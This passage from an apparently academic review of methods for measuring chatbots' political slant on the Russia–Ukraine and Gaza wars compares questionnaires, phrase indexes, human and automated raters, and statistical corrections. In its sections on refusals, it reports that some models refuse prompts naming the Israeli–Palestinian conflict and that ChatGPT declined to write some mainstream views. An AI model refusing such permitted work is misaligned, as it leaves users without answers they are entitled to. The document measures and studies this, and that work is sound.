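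All five models rated the Ukrainian versions more positively on average, with Llama 3 showing the smallest gap. For negative statements, the published total of absolute gaps is 291 for Llama 3 and 1,490 for Mistral. These totals are useful only for comparing models. They probably add up gaps for individual statements rather than category averages, since a total of 1,490 over 15 categories would require gaps averaging about 99 points out of a possible 100, and the study's charts show more moderate averages.

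Mirrored sentences still describe unequal situations, because one country invaded the other. A model may rate a Russian call for peace lower than a Ukrainian one because readers have reason to doubt it. A model can also rate a sentence as gloomy while agreeing with it, so sentiment doesn't measure agreement. Translating the statement into Russian or Ukrainian changed the ratings only slightly, and by less than telling the model to answer as a citizen of either country. Chupilkin found that language had larger effects, but used newer models and a different task.

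### Opposite findings on Gaza

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and defends Israel. The ADL's *Generating Hate* presents answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama to 86 statements, with 8,600 queries per model. The statements fall into six categories: bias against Jews, bias against Israel, the Israel-Hamas war, conspiracy theories about Jews and Israel, conspiracy theories about the Holocaust, and unrelated conspiracy theories for comparison. One statement is that Jews in business go out of their way to hire other Jews.

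The models chose from four answers, scored from 1 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree", with the order reversed where agreement was the unbiased answer. GPT scored lowest of the four models on half of the questions about the war. According to the study's press release, ADL's *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025), GPT and Claude "struggled to provide consistent, fact-based answers" about the war.

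The scores themselves are less alarming. The average across all models and statements was 3.57 when the prompt didn't name the user and 3.4 when it did. A model that rejected every hostile claim, but only "somewhat", would score 3. ADL also asked the models for "the most likely answer", which could mean the true answer or the one most people would give. It concedes that using one scale for every statement risks treating factual errors and prejudice alike.

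ADL left refusals out of the averages. Llama gave no usable answer 26% of the time, compared with 1% for Gemini. Llama's average would be 0.78 points higher if its missing answers were all counted as 4s than if they were all counted as 1s. That difference is larger than the gap on the Holocaust statements, where Llama scored 3.3 and most of the other models scored 3.8 or 3.9.

ADL's test can't establish that a model favours the Palestinians over Israel, because none of its categories covers bias against Palestinians. A model that agreed too readily with harsh claims about anyone would get the same score as one that did so only when the claims were about Israel.

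King, Abbas and Jegić (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The political economy of AI*. They found that ChatGPT's writing in both English and Arabic was biased against Palestinians. Their evidence was loaded wording and the omission of subjects such as the historical and legal background, Palestinians' status as refugees, and their right of return. They too looked for bias against one side only, and they wrote from a declared position, describing Palestine as "a site of digital occupation".

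Both findings could be correct, even for the same model. ADL's items are hostile claims that a model should reject, while King and colleagues looked for facts and rights that an answer should include. A chatbot could "somewhat agree" with a harsh claim about Israel's conduct and also leave the right of return out of a summary of the conflict. To learn which side it favours, researchers would also have to ask whether it agrees with equally harsh claims about Palestinians and look for omissions that hurt Israel.

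Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, treated the two sides symmetrically and used free text. They wrote 61 invented scenarios in which one country's forces commit a crime under international law against another country, then swapped the countries. Seven open-weight models classified the act legally, rated its severity, and defended both the attacker and the target. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two versions of each answer, scored the difference from 0 to 15, and named the country that the model had treated better.

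| Countries | Better treatment for the first | Better treatment for the second | No clear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | 28 | 176 | 48 |
| Israel–Palestine | 102 | 75 | 82 |
| Iran–Israel | 22 | 171 | 66 |

The result for Ukraine is clear, and it mostly held when the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude. In a smaller set of answers with a clear direction, Ukraine's share fell only from 82% to 72%. Israel's share against Palestine fell from 69% to 36%, and a simpler prompt that asked Claude only for the direction also reversed the overall result. The test therefore found no dependable lean between Israel and Palestine. It also used legal analysis of imaginary attacks, so even a robust lean would not have shown whether chatbots describe the actual war in Gaza fairly.

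### Whether fixed answers predict free ones

Few people ask a chatbot to rate statements, so a questionnaire matters to ordinary users only if it predicts how the chatbot answers their own questions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that it often did not. Most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to choose one of its fixed answers. The models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed depending on how researchers forced the choice, how the statements were paraphrased, and whether the models could respond at length.

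That study tested models that companies have long since replaced, but its argument shaped later work. Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench the following year so that researchers could look for a consistent stance in realistic writing tasks. They point out that a consistent stance is sometimes desirable. For example, few people would object to a model that always wrote that civilians in a war deserve protection.

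Later research is divided on how much the format matters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews several findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' choices were close to random after correcting for their tendency to pick particular letters and positions. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects when models could answer freely. Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers across the two formats. These studies cover different models and subjects, and none of these findings concerns a war.

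*GYROval* also gives a reason why a questionnaire could look more reliable than it is. Models often answer related survey items consistently, but they are less consistent when responding to everyday queries. The explicit wording of a survey item may let a model recognise what the item tests and give a socially acceptable answer. If so, a model could easily recognise and reject a statement that Russia's intervention was "necessary", but would have no such clue when asked to summarise the past week's fighting.

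*Templated or fully synthetic?*, which builds on IssueBench, finds that the way researchers construct realistic prompts can also distort the stance they measure. A prompt made by inserting a subject into a template may not resemble what a person interested in that subject would write.

Defenders of fixed-answer tests value them mainly for comparison. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the Political Compass Test misses much of a model's reasoning, but calls it "a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison". It also cites earlier work by Rozado, in which models leaned the same way on a range of political tests. The paper makes claims only about positions on the test.

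A common scale is a strong argument for questionnaires when a war is discussed in many languages. A phrase index from Russian texts has no common unit with one from Ukrainian or Swahili texts, whereas Chupilkin's balance uses the same twenty claims and the same range in every language. This advantage depends on good translation, and the ratings may still fail to predict the models' ordinary answers. A gap between Russian and Ukrainian ratings is good evidence that language changes the models' responses to those claims, but weaker evidence that Russian speakers who ask for news about the war get a different account of it.

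Researchers can also make answers to fixed-choice questions more stable. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) shows a model how one survey participant answered other questions, then has it predict that person's yes or no to the question being tested. Repeating this with many participants averages out the effect of any one person's politics. The examples also show the model what a valid answer looks like, which helps with base models. But the result is a prediction about people, and a model could predict Ukrainian respondents' answers well without favouring Ukraine in its own writing.

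### Questionnaires and text measures compared

A questionnaire records a model's position on explicit claims, so it can miss slant, which lies in wording, sources and choice of facts. A model could reject all ten of Chupilkin's pro-Russian statements and still describe every battle from Russian briefings. Questionnaire answers do have a clear direction, however. If a model agrees that Ukraine should give up Crimea, readers know what it endorsed, but a phrase score of 0.15 means little to them without the reference texts.

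The two methods also differ in who defines the sides. A phrase index uses the language of officials or journalists on each side, while researchers who write a questionnaire compose both sides' claims themselves and may do it badly or unfairly. They could reduce this risk by taking the statements from speeches and by asking each government's supporters whether the statements on their side express what they believe. Supporters of Ukraine might well prefer other claims to the ones Chupilkin attributed to them.

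Both approaches are sensitive to wording. A questionnaire has few items, so one badly worded statement can strongly affect the result, but researchers can drop each statement in turn and see what changes. In free text, almost any change to the prompt alters the answer. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of a scenario, the answers differed by an average of 2.54 points, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. About two-thirds of the apparent effect of the swap therefore had nothing to do with the countries. Any study of free text needs a baseline like this, and a questionnaire needs the same test with paraphrased statements.

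Refusals are easier to count in a questionnaire than in free text, where a model may engage with one side's case and dispute the other's, but they can damage the result just as much. Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, rejected the premise of a scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of Abboud and colleagues' main comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for uneven treatment, partly because it often refused both versions, which is even-handed but unhelpful.

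Attia (2026), in *Algorithmic Framing of Conflict*, found that Gemini refused more prompts when they named the Israeli–Palestinian conflict than when the names were removed. Because Attia removed both sides' names together, the result suggests that Gemini avoids the subject, not that it prefers a side. Attia ran each prompt only once, in mid-2024. Requests for text can also reveal refusals that ratings miss. Motoki et al. found that ChatGPT repeatedly declined to write content representing some mainstream American views, citing misinformation and bias. A model might rate a government's argument for a war but refuse to write a speech that makes it.

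Questionnaires cost much less than text measures. Chupilkin collected all 67,200 responses without any funding, and a program could turn each one into a number. A phrase index for the same study would have needed texts from both sides in 112 languages, and some of these, such as Sango, may have very few Ukrainian government statements. Abboud and colleagues had Claude judge each of 5,600 pairs of answers twice, and cite cost as one reason for not including commercial models.

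How realistic a test is depends more on the prompt than on the form of the answer. Free-text tests can also use prompts unlike most people's questions, such as Rozado's prompts about public figures and Abboud and colleagues' invented war crimes. Users probably often ask questions such as "Who is to blame for the war?", and they want an explicit position in reply.

### A study that would use both

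No published study seems to have given the same models a questionnaire on which side of a war they favour, scored the slant of their free text about that war, and compared the results. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues came closest, asking models both fixed-answer and open questions about Ukraine and Gaza. Their aim, though, was to measure how far loaded wording moved the models' views on British and Australian policy, rather than to test whether a model's ratings predict its slant towards a belligerent. Rozado used both methods on American politics, with mixed results for base models. Shabat and colleagues scored only text.

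Such a study could start from Chupilkin's ten topics. For each one, researchers would write a neutral question, such as why Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and two realistic requests, perhaps for a short news report and help with a school essay. Every model would rate the paired statements and answer the open prompts, each in a new conversation so that the ratings could not influence the texts. Running the test in English, Russian and Ukrainian would show whether models also write more pro-Russian prose in the languages in which they give more pro-Russian ratings.

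The texts would need at least two scores. For the first, someone who has not seen the ratings would judge the position the texts take on the paired statements, to show whether the format alone changes a model's stance. The second would be a slant index, built separately for each language, to show whether stance and wording are correlated. A third score could measure omissions.

Noise in either measure will weaken the correlation between them. If the reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent repeats of it, the usual correction is

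true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of ratings × reliability of text scores)

If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 and the phrase index 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.5 between them would imply a true one of about 0.79. Without correcting for unreliability, researchers might conclude that questionnaires predict text poorly when the phrase index was simply noisy. To estimate the reliabilities, they could split the topics in half at random many times, score each half separately, and adjust for each half having fewer topics than the full test.

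The number of models matters more than the number of answers. With 12 models, a correlation must reach 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. With 30, it needs to reach only 0.36, but several versions of the same model do not count as independent cases. The researchers should also calculate the correlation separately for each kind of prompt, because a questionnaire might predict how a model answers a direct question about blame but not how it writes news reports.

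## Testing whether a score measures slant

An index can rank chatbots in the same order every time and still measure something other than slant, such as how much they write like a news agency, how often they mention Kharkiv, or how many facts they get right. Validation means looking for evidence that the score reflects slant rather than one of these differences. It takes several checks because each rules out only some of the alternatives.

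### Answers that favour a side on purpose

A positive control is a text or model that researchers have made to favour a known side. If an index gives similar scores to an answer written to favour Russia and one written to favour Ukraine, a score near the middle for ordinary answers is not evidence that they are neutral.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer questions on 20 disputed American policies, such as gun control and abortion. It wrote one answer for each side and a balanced one with a paragraph for each. They also collected ordinary answers from five models. More than 7,400 Americans then rated their approval of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which model had written them or how.

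| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |

The ratings detect slant in both directions about equally well. The deliberately slanted answers also provide a scale for ordinary answers, whose gap is a little under half the gap for answers written to please liberals. Researchers could likewise report a war score as a fraction of the score for an openly pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian answer.

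*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) built positive controls into its measure. Eleven models each wrote ten passages for, ten against and ten neutral on each of 14 topics in 16 languages. For every combination of model, language and topic, a program learned to separate the embeddings of the passages for and against, then calculated where the neutral ones fell between them. The average positions of the passages for and against were in the right order in 94.9% of the combinations. Given one passage for and one against, the program would rank the pair correctly only about 79% of the time.

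This design needs no texts from governments or newspapers and no translation of the answers, which would be a great advantage in measuring slant on a war. But each model defines the ends of its own scale. In the study, an automated judge rated passages against a position as more hedged than passages for it, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. If a chatbot likewise hedged more when defending Russia than when defending Ukraine, its cautious neutral answers might land near the Russian end just because they hedge.

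Another option is to give the judge one-sided answers for comparison. The judge in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* compares each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing answer to the same question and places it on a scale from 1 to 5. It also scores helpfulness, so a model can't do well by avoiding the question. A judge of answers about a war would need the same safeguard, because otherwise it would rate a chatbot that refused to discuss Gaza as balanced.

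Researchers can also train a whole model to favour a side. *Propaganda AI* trained a model to take a fixed stance whenever a certain concept came up, then checked whether its audit detected this. The audit looks for answers that are unusually uniform and also unlike those of other models, so it could miss a slant that all the models share. RightwingGPT was also a control of this kind, and its weak score cast doubt on the zero point in Rozado's study for the Manhattan Institute. For a war, the training texts should come from different speakers than the reference texts. Otherwise the index may only match phrases already in the reference texts.

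Openly partisan text is an easy test, because an index could pass it by counting a few official slogans and still miss subtler slant. A harder test starts with a balanced report of a missile strike and deletes one thing at a time, first the accused government's denial, then the attacker's name, then every quotation from one side's officials. A phrase index would probably miss most of these deletions.

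### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the index where there should be no slant. The simplest version is a permutation test on the reference texts, in which a program repeatedly shuffles the labels for the speakers' sides, rebuilds the index and scores the same chatbot answers. If many of the shuffled scores are as far from the midpoint as the real score, the real score could be noise.

Shuffling can't rule out that a score reflects topic or style, because it removes those differences together with the difference in slant. If Russian speakers mention NATO more often, an index that measures only talk of NATO will easily pass the shuffling test. Amayuelas and colleagues faced a similar limit. They found that the average of ten models predicted how the eleventh model's neutral point varied across languages and topics, with a mean correlation of 0.61. By shuffling the language labels 500 times,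 they established that the correlation was not due to chance. But all the models had received the same translated prompts, so the pattern could come from the translations instead of the languages.

To test whether a score reflects style rather than slant, researchers can score answers about a war in which neither Russia nor Ukraine fought, such as Sri Lanka's civil war. If one chatbot scores 0.20 closer to Ukraine than another on the Ukraine war, and 0.15 closer on the Sri Lankan war, most of the 0.20 difference is probably style. Researchers should also check how many of the index's listed phrases appear in the Sri Lankan answers. If none do, the index will show no difference between the chatbots on that war, even if style affects their scores on the Ukraine war.

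That test would miss a problem with place names, since an answer about Sri Lanka won't mention Kharkiv. To check for one, a researcher can ask the chatbot to describe the architecture of Kharkiv and then of Belgorod. If the first description scores as Ukrainian and the second as Russian, the subject is affecting the score.

Researchers can also change a part of the prompt that should not affect the score. Amayuelas and colleagues swapped neutral expressions such as "about" and "regarding", which moved the neutral point by 0.163 units after they corrected for sampling noise. Changing the language moved it by 0.284 units, but changing the model moved it by only 0.085, about half as much as swapping the neutral expressions. Researchers who compare two chatbots with a single wording could therefore easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the chatbots.

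### How Americans rated chatbots' slant

Controls and placebos show whether an index responds to the right things, but not whether readers would notice the slant it measures. To test that, researchers need an external criterion, such as human ratings.

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans which way the answers leaned. The raters compared answers head to head without knowing which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports a total of 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

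*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which seemed the least slanted. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok came out furthest left in a later run, from the summer of 2025.

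Rozado's combined ranking had nearly the opposite order, with Gemini among the most slanted models and Grok among the least. The companies released new versions between the two rankings, so each could have been accurate when it was made. Still, anyone claiming that a phrase score reflects what readers notice should have people rate the same answers the index scored.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less slant in the answers and rated them higher in quality. Polarization Research Lab reports that the drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. This is a useful check on the slant ratings because they moved in the expected direction after a deliberate change.

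It's less clear what the raters were responding to. Harrison notes that the neutral answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Such words may fairly describe a dispute about values, such as the one over the death penalty, a topic in the study. If the perpetrators of a massacre are known, such words would make an answer about it less accurate, but raters might still find the answer more neutral. Hall told Harrison that what users consider neutral may not always be factually correct.

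### Who should rate answers about a war

Strong supporters of either side are poor judges of whether coverage is neutral. In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut, after Israeli forces had moved into the west of the city. In the original experiment on this kind of judgment, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 had neutral or mixed feelings.

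| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Both groups of partisans had watched the same programmes, and each thought them biased towards the other side. Christen (2002) lists two later studies that also found this hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues concluded that the effect had two sources. The groups remembered different content, as their estimates of favourable references show. They also judged the same content differently, since people who believe the facts are on their side will find evenly split coverage unfair.

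The make-up of the panel can therefore determine the result. A simple average of the 95 partisans' ratings is 4.0, which suggests that the news was hostile to Israel. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 4.8, or almost fair. The averages differ only because the pro-Israeli group was larger.

Using only neutral raters doesn't solve the problem. The neutral students were closer to the pro-Israeli group on every measure, but Vallone and colleagues warned against treating them as a standard of truth. Americans who called themselves neutral might have been more sympathetic to Israel than they realised. Neutral students who knew little about the conflict agreed with the pro-Israeli group, while better-informed ones fell midway between the two partisan groups. Among the partisans, those who said they knew most saw the most bias, so recruiting experts with strong views could make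 the problem worse.

The effect isn't universal. Vallone and colleagues had earlier failed to find it in articles about the 1980 presidential election, apparently because few of their raters still cared strongly. Stray and colleagues found that the two sides of an issue approved of balanced chatbot answers almost equally. On abortion, though, conservatives approved of the balanced answer much less than of one written for their side. Many people feel at least as strongly about a war.

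Stray and colleagues' results also show why a study needs raters from both sides. When people rated whether answers were fair, they scored balanced answers within about 2% of answers written for their own side. Raters can therefore miss slant in their own favour.

To test whether a score measures slant on a war, researchers should recruit supporters of both sides, group them by their answers to a question about that war, and report each group's results separately. Party and nationality are weaker guides to which side someone supports, because many American issues in Stray and colleagues' data fitted the liberal–conservative scale poorly, and many Russians oppose their government's war. Some of those Russians may not answer the question frankly, since criticising the war can lead to prosecution.

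Head-to-head comparisons would also help. Suppose people rate two answers on a scale from 1 (pro-Russian) to 9 (pro-Ukrainian). Ukraine's supporters rate them 3 and 5, while Russia's supporters rate them 5 and 7. The groups disagree about which answer is fair, but both find the second one two points more favourable to Ukraine. If the hostile media effect shifts all of a group's ratings by the same amount, it doesn't change the difference between two ratings. Vallone and colleagues couldn't test this because all their participants saw the same programmes.

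A slant score can be tested against public behaviour without anyone having to judge fairness. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* used articles shared by politicians to train its measure and human ratings to test it. A war study could instead build its index from official statements, then test whether the index predicts which news articles each government's embassies share. Chupilkin's correlations with UN votes and aid are a looser check, because they concern whole countries.

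The size of such a correlation matters more than its statistical significance. Wang and colleagues found modest correlations between their phrase index and seven other measures. All were significant, but with 10,000 texts even a correlation of 0.02 is significant. But low agreement doesn't always mean that a measure is faulty. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models' apparent politics depend on the instrument used, so researchers need to decide beforehand which kind of judgment or behaviour their score should predict.

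### Automated raters that disagree

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model instead. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* used BERT, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to label about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles as left, centre or right. The table gives the share of articles labelled right minus the share labelled left, in percentage points, for the period after each war began.

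| Coverage | BERT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, Ukraine | +26 | −20 | −1 |
| Guardian, Ukraine | +12 | −40 | −6 |
| BBC, Israel–Hamas | +35 | −33 | −7 |
| Guardian, Israel–Hamas | +12 | −57 | −28 |

BERT placed the Guardian and the BBC on the right in both wars, DeepSeek placed them on the left, and Gemini labelled most articles as centrist. All three placed the Guardian to the left of the BBC on each war, so raters that put the centre in different places can still rank outlets in the same order.

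The models' labels disagreed about how the Guardian's coverage of Israel and the Palestinians changed after October 2023. It moved 29 points to the right by BERT's labels, but 14 points to the left by DeepSeek's and 9 points to the left by Gemini's. The researchers had deliberately not defined "left", "centre" and "right" in their prompts to Gemini and DeepSeek, and they had no human labels, so they couldn't tell which model was correct, if any.

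People can also disagree about which side a phrase favors. "Hamas-run health ministry" was the BBC's most frequent three-word phrase on the Gaza war, with 1,053 uses. The study suggests that this reflects reporting from Hamas's perspective, but AlShebli and colleagues counted such attributions as casting doubt on Palestinian casualty figures. Before using a phrase list, researchers could ask supporters of both sides which side each phrase helps.

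Agreement between automated raters is some reassurance that a score measures slant. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models from different developers judge whether pairs of answers treated both sides of an issue alike. The share judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the model, but the three agreed on which topics were treated most unevenly and in which direction. However, models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and *AI's Political Architecture* reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of the American public.

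Researchers therefore still need to compare the scores with human ratings. For individual passages, Amayuelas and colleagues found correlations of 0.31 to 0.37 between their embedding-based scores and each of three human raters, while the human raters correlated at 0.64 with one another. Agreement was better for averages over whole topics, at 0.51 to 0.77, so their scores are more trustworthy for broad patterns than for single answers.

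### Correcting automated ratings with a human sample

Researchers can have a model rate every answer and people rate a random sample, then use the sample to correct the model's average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this. It gives valid margins of error without any assumptions about how the automated rater works. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents, the corrected average is

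estimate = λ × A + (H − λ × B)

Here *A* is the average automated rating of the answers that people did not rate. *H* is the average human rating of the answers that people did rate, and *B* is the average automated rating of those same answers. The weight λ sets how much the automated ratings count. If λ is 0, the estimate is just *H*.

Suppose a chatbot has given 1,200 answers about Ukraine, and a model rates each from −1 (favours Russia) to 1 (favours Ukraine). People rate a random 200 of them. The model's average is 0.30 for the other 1,000 answers and 0.28 for the 200, while the human average for the 200 is 0.12. With λ = 1, the estimate is

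0.30 + (0.12 − 0.28) = 0.14

The automated rater scored answers 0.16 too favourable to Ukraine on average, which accounts for more than half of the apparent slant. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the rater is biased.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the two kinds of rating correlate. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, automated ones 0.45, and the answers are independent. The 200 human ratings alone give a standard error of 0.035. If the automated ratings correlate with them at 0.8, the method reduces the standard error to 0.026, about what 375 human ratings alone would give.

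If the correlation is only 0.35, similar to Amayuelas and colleagues' figures for single passages, the standard error with λ = 1 rises to 0.041, which is worse than ignoring the automated ratings. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing λ from the data. The best value here is about 0.32, which gives a standard error just under 0.034. The thousand automated ratings then add about as much information as 23 more human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat automated labels as human ones when planning a study will choose too small a sample.

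Each chatbot and language needs its own human sample, because a rater's errors may differ between them. For example, a model used as a rater might give more lenient scores to answers from its own developer's chatbots, and a single correction for all chatbots would leave that bias in the comparison. Like the full set of answers, each human sample should cover as many events as possible.

The correction moves the estimate towards the human raters' opinion, including any slant they share. For a war, one supporter of each side could rate every answer in the sample, and *H* could be the average of their ratings. Both sides would then count equally, even if the researchers could find more supporters of one than of the other.

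### When one side is right more often

An accurate chatbot can score as slanted on an index that has passed all these checks. Suppose Russia and Ukraine make opposing claims about 100 events, and Ukraine's claim is true for 80 of them and Russia's for the other 20. A chatbot that is always right will side with Ukraine 80 times. It would have to be wrong at least 30 times to side with each government equally often.

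Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring only how chatbots word agreed facts. They could give every chatbot the same list of facts about a missile strike, all accepted by both governments, and ask for a short report that uses them all. Differences in what the chatbots know should then have little effect on the score.

Even when both governments agree on a fact, though, some words describe it more accurately than others. Both accept that Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, but "invasion" describes this better than "special military operation". An index that treats the two terms as equal and opposite penalises plain language. It would be safer to count only pairs in which both terms are accurate, such as "were killed" and "died". The larger problem is that either government can remove a fact from the list by denying it. If Russia denies shelling a hospital, the test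 leaves out who shelled it, although this may be what readers most want to know.

A second approach is to score accuracy separately for each side's claims. Researchers would need claims that later evidence has settled, including true and false ones from both governments. In this invented example, 80 claims favour each side.

| Type of claim | Number | Accepted by a perfectly accurate chatbot | Accepted by the tested chatbot |
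|---|---|---|---|
| True, favours Ukraine | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| True, favours Russia | 20 | 100% | 70% |
| False, favours Ukraine | 20 | 0% | 20% |
| False, favours Russia | 60 | 0% | 10% |

The tested chatbot is slanted towards Ukraine, because it accepts true pro-Ukrainian claims 20 percentage points more often than true pro-Russian ones, and false pro-Ukrainian claims 10 points more often than false pro-Russian ones. Its overall acceptance rates make it seem slightly less favourable to Ukraine than the accurate chatbot. It accepts 72.5% of the pro-Ukrainian claims and 25% of the pro-Russian ones, a gap of 47.5 points, while the accurate chatbot accepts 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 points. The overall gap doesn't reveal the slant because the tested chatbot also rejects some true claims and accepts some false ones on both sides.

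Comparing true claims only with other true claims, and false claims only with other false ones, answers the objection because a perfectly accurate chatbot would have no gap in either comparison. An overall accuracy score would not be enough, since standard accuracy measures missed the leanings that Shabat and colleagues found.

Suitable claims are hard to find. Evidence settles some disputes only after years, and supporters of one side may reject whoever judged them. A government's later admission that its claim was false would be harder to dispute, but such admissions are rare. The claims should also be about equally well known. If English-language newspapers reported Ukraine's true claims more widely than Russia's, a chatbot might accept Ukraine's more often because they appeared more often in its training data. Its answers would still favour Ukraine, but they would need a different remedy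 than if the chatbot had been trained on both sets of facts and rejected only Russia's.

Researchers can also report only how chatbots compare with one another, as economists do with newspapers. This avoids the need to define neutrality, but it doesn't fully separate slant from accuracy. In the example with 100 events, a chatbot that gets 90% of them right, whichever side the truth favours, will side with Ukraine 74 times on average. One that gets 60% right will do so 56 times. The second seems less pro-Ukrainian only because it makes more mistakes. Relative scores are therefore most reliable when the chatbots are similarly accurate, and they can't reveal a slant that all the chatbots share.

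*AI's Political Architecture* argues that contested political issues have no ground truth, so researchers can measure only relative bias. That is reasonable for questions of value, such as whether Ukraine should give up territory for peace. It doesn't apply to the question of who shelled a hospital, which has a correct answer even if nobody can yet prove it. Researchers could compare chatbots' positions on questions of value, test which true and false claims they accept on questions of fact, and report the two results separately.

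## Finding what causes slant in a model's answers

Economists measured the slant of newspapers mainly to explain it. Limits on how many papers one company may own could make the press more diverse if slant comes from owners, but would change little if newspapers print what their readers want. Gentzkow and Shapiro used their 2010 index to compare these two explanations. A language model's slant has more possible causes, but researchers can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a newspaper.

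### Readers and owners of American newspapers

Newspapers used more Republican language in places that voted more heavily for Bush. Each additional 10 percentage points of the vote for Bush in a paper's home market was associated with a slant score 0.015 higher, more than a third of a standard deviation. The local vote accounted for nearly 20% of the variation in slant between papers.

This correlation could mean that newspapers change their readers' politics rather than the reverse. To test this, Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the estimate using only the part of each market's politics that could be predicted from church attendance between 1972 and 1998. Church attendance is closely related to voting, but a newspaper's slant is unlikely to affect it. The estimate hardly changed, although its margin of error was four times as wide. The relationship was also about as strong among papers with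 the same owner, which suggests that it doesn't arise from conservative owners buying papers in conservative places.

Papers with the same owner tended to have similar slants, with a correlation of 0.29 between a paper's slant and the average slant of its owner's other papers. But companies tend to buy papers near the ones they already own, where readers have similar politics and reporters cover the same regional subjects. To separate the effect of ownership from that of geography, Gentzkow and Shapiro relied on companies that owned papers in different regions. The New York Times Company, for example, also owned papers in Sarasota, Florida, and Spartanburg, South Carolina. After they subtracted the slant predicted by a paper's state and local vote, the correlation fell to 0.09, which could be due to chance.

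In the preferred model in "What Drives Media Slant?", readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in newspapers' slant within states. Owners explained 4%, which was not statistically significant, and their political donations did not predict slant either. One likely reason is cost, since the study estimates that a newspaper one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18% of its variable profit.

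The owners' share could be as high as about 13%, given the margin of error on the 4% estimate. The percentages for both readers and owners are small partly because noise may make up 63% of the variation in scores. If so, readers account for more than half of the real variation and owners for about a tenth. These proportions apply to commercial newspapers in peacetime America, and a government that owns a news agency during a war probably cares less about profit than the owners of those newspapers do.

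### The possible causes for a chatbot

A chatbot's developer is like a newspaper's owner, and its users are like the readers. Training data and retrieved pages partly play the role of reporters and their sources, and post-training is a little like editing. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same articles for everyone in its market, a chatbot can adapt its answer to one person's language and wording. Testing each possible cause of slant requires a different comparison.

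| Possible cause | What researchers can vary | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The texts that copies of one model learn from | Companies rarely disclose their data, and training large models repeatedly costs too much |
| Post-training | Whether a model has had it, or which kind | Base models answer questions poorly |
| Retrieved pages | The pages a model receives with the question | Ordinary search results keep changing |
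| User's language | The language of the question | Translation can change the question |
| Developer | The company whose model answers | Companies' models also differ in data and post-training |

The developer's influence is the hardest of these causes to isolate. Gentzkow and Shapiro could compare one owner's newspapers across many markets, but there are only a few leading developers, and each makes its own choices about all the other factors in the table.

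Researchers could calculate how much of the variation in war scores is associated with the developer and how much with the language, but the result would depend on which models and languages they included. Language will account for more of the variation in a study of 112 languages and three similar models than in a study of two languages and thirty models. It is more useful to report how far the score moves when the developer or the language changes.

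### State media in a model's training data

The most thorough attempt to trace slant to training data is *State media control influences large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues. It covers how models portray governments, not wars, and five of its six studies are about China, where the researchers could identify news that the Communist Party had scripted or selected. They had 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

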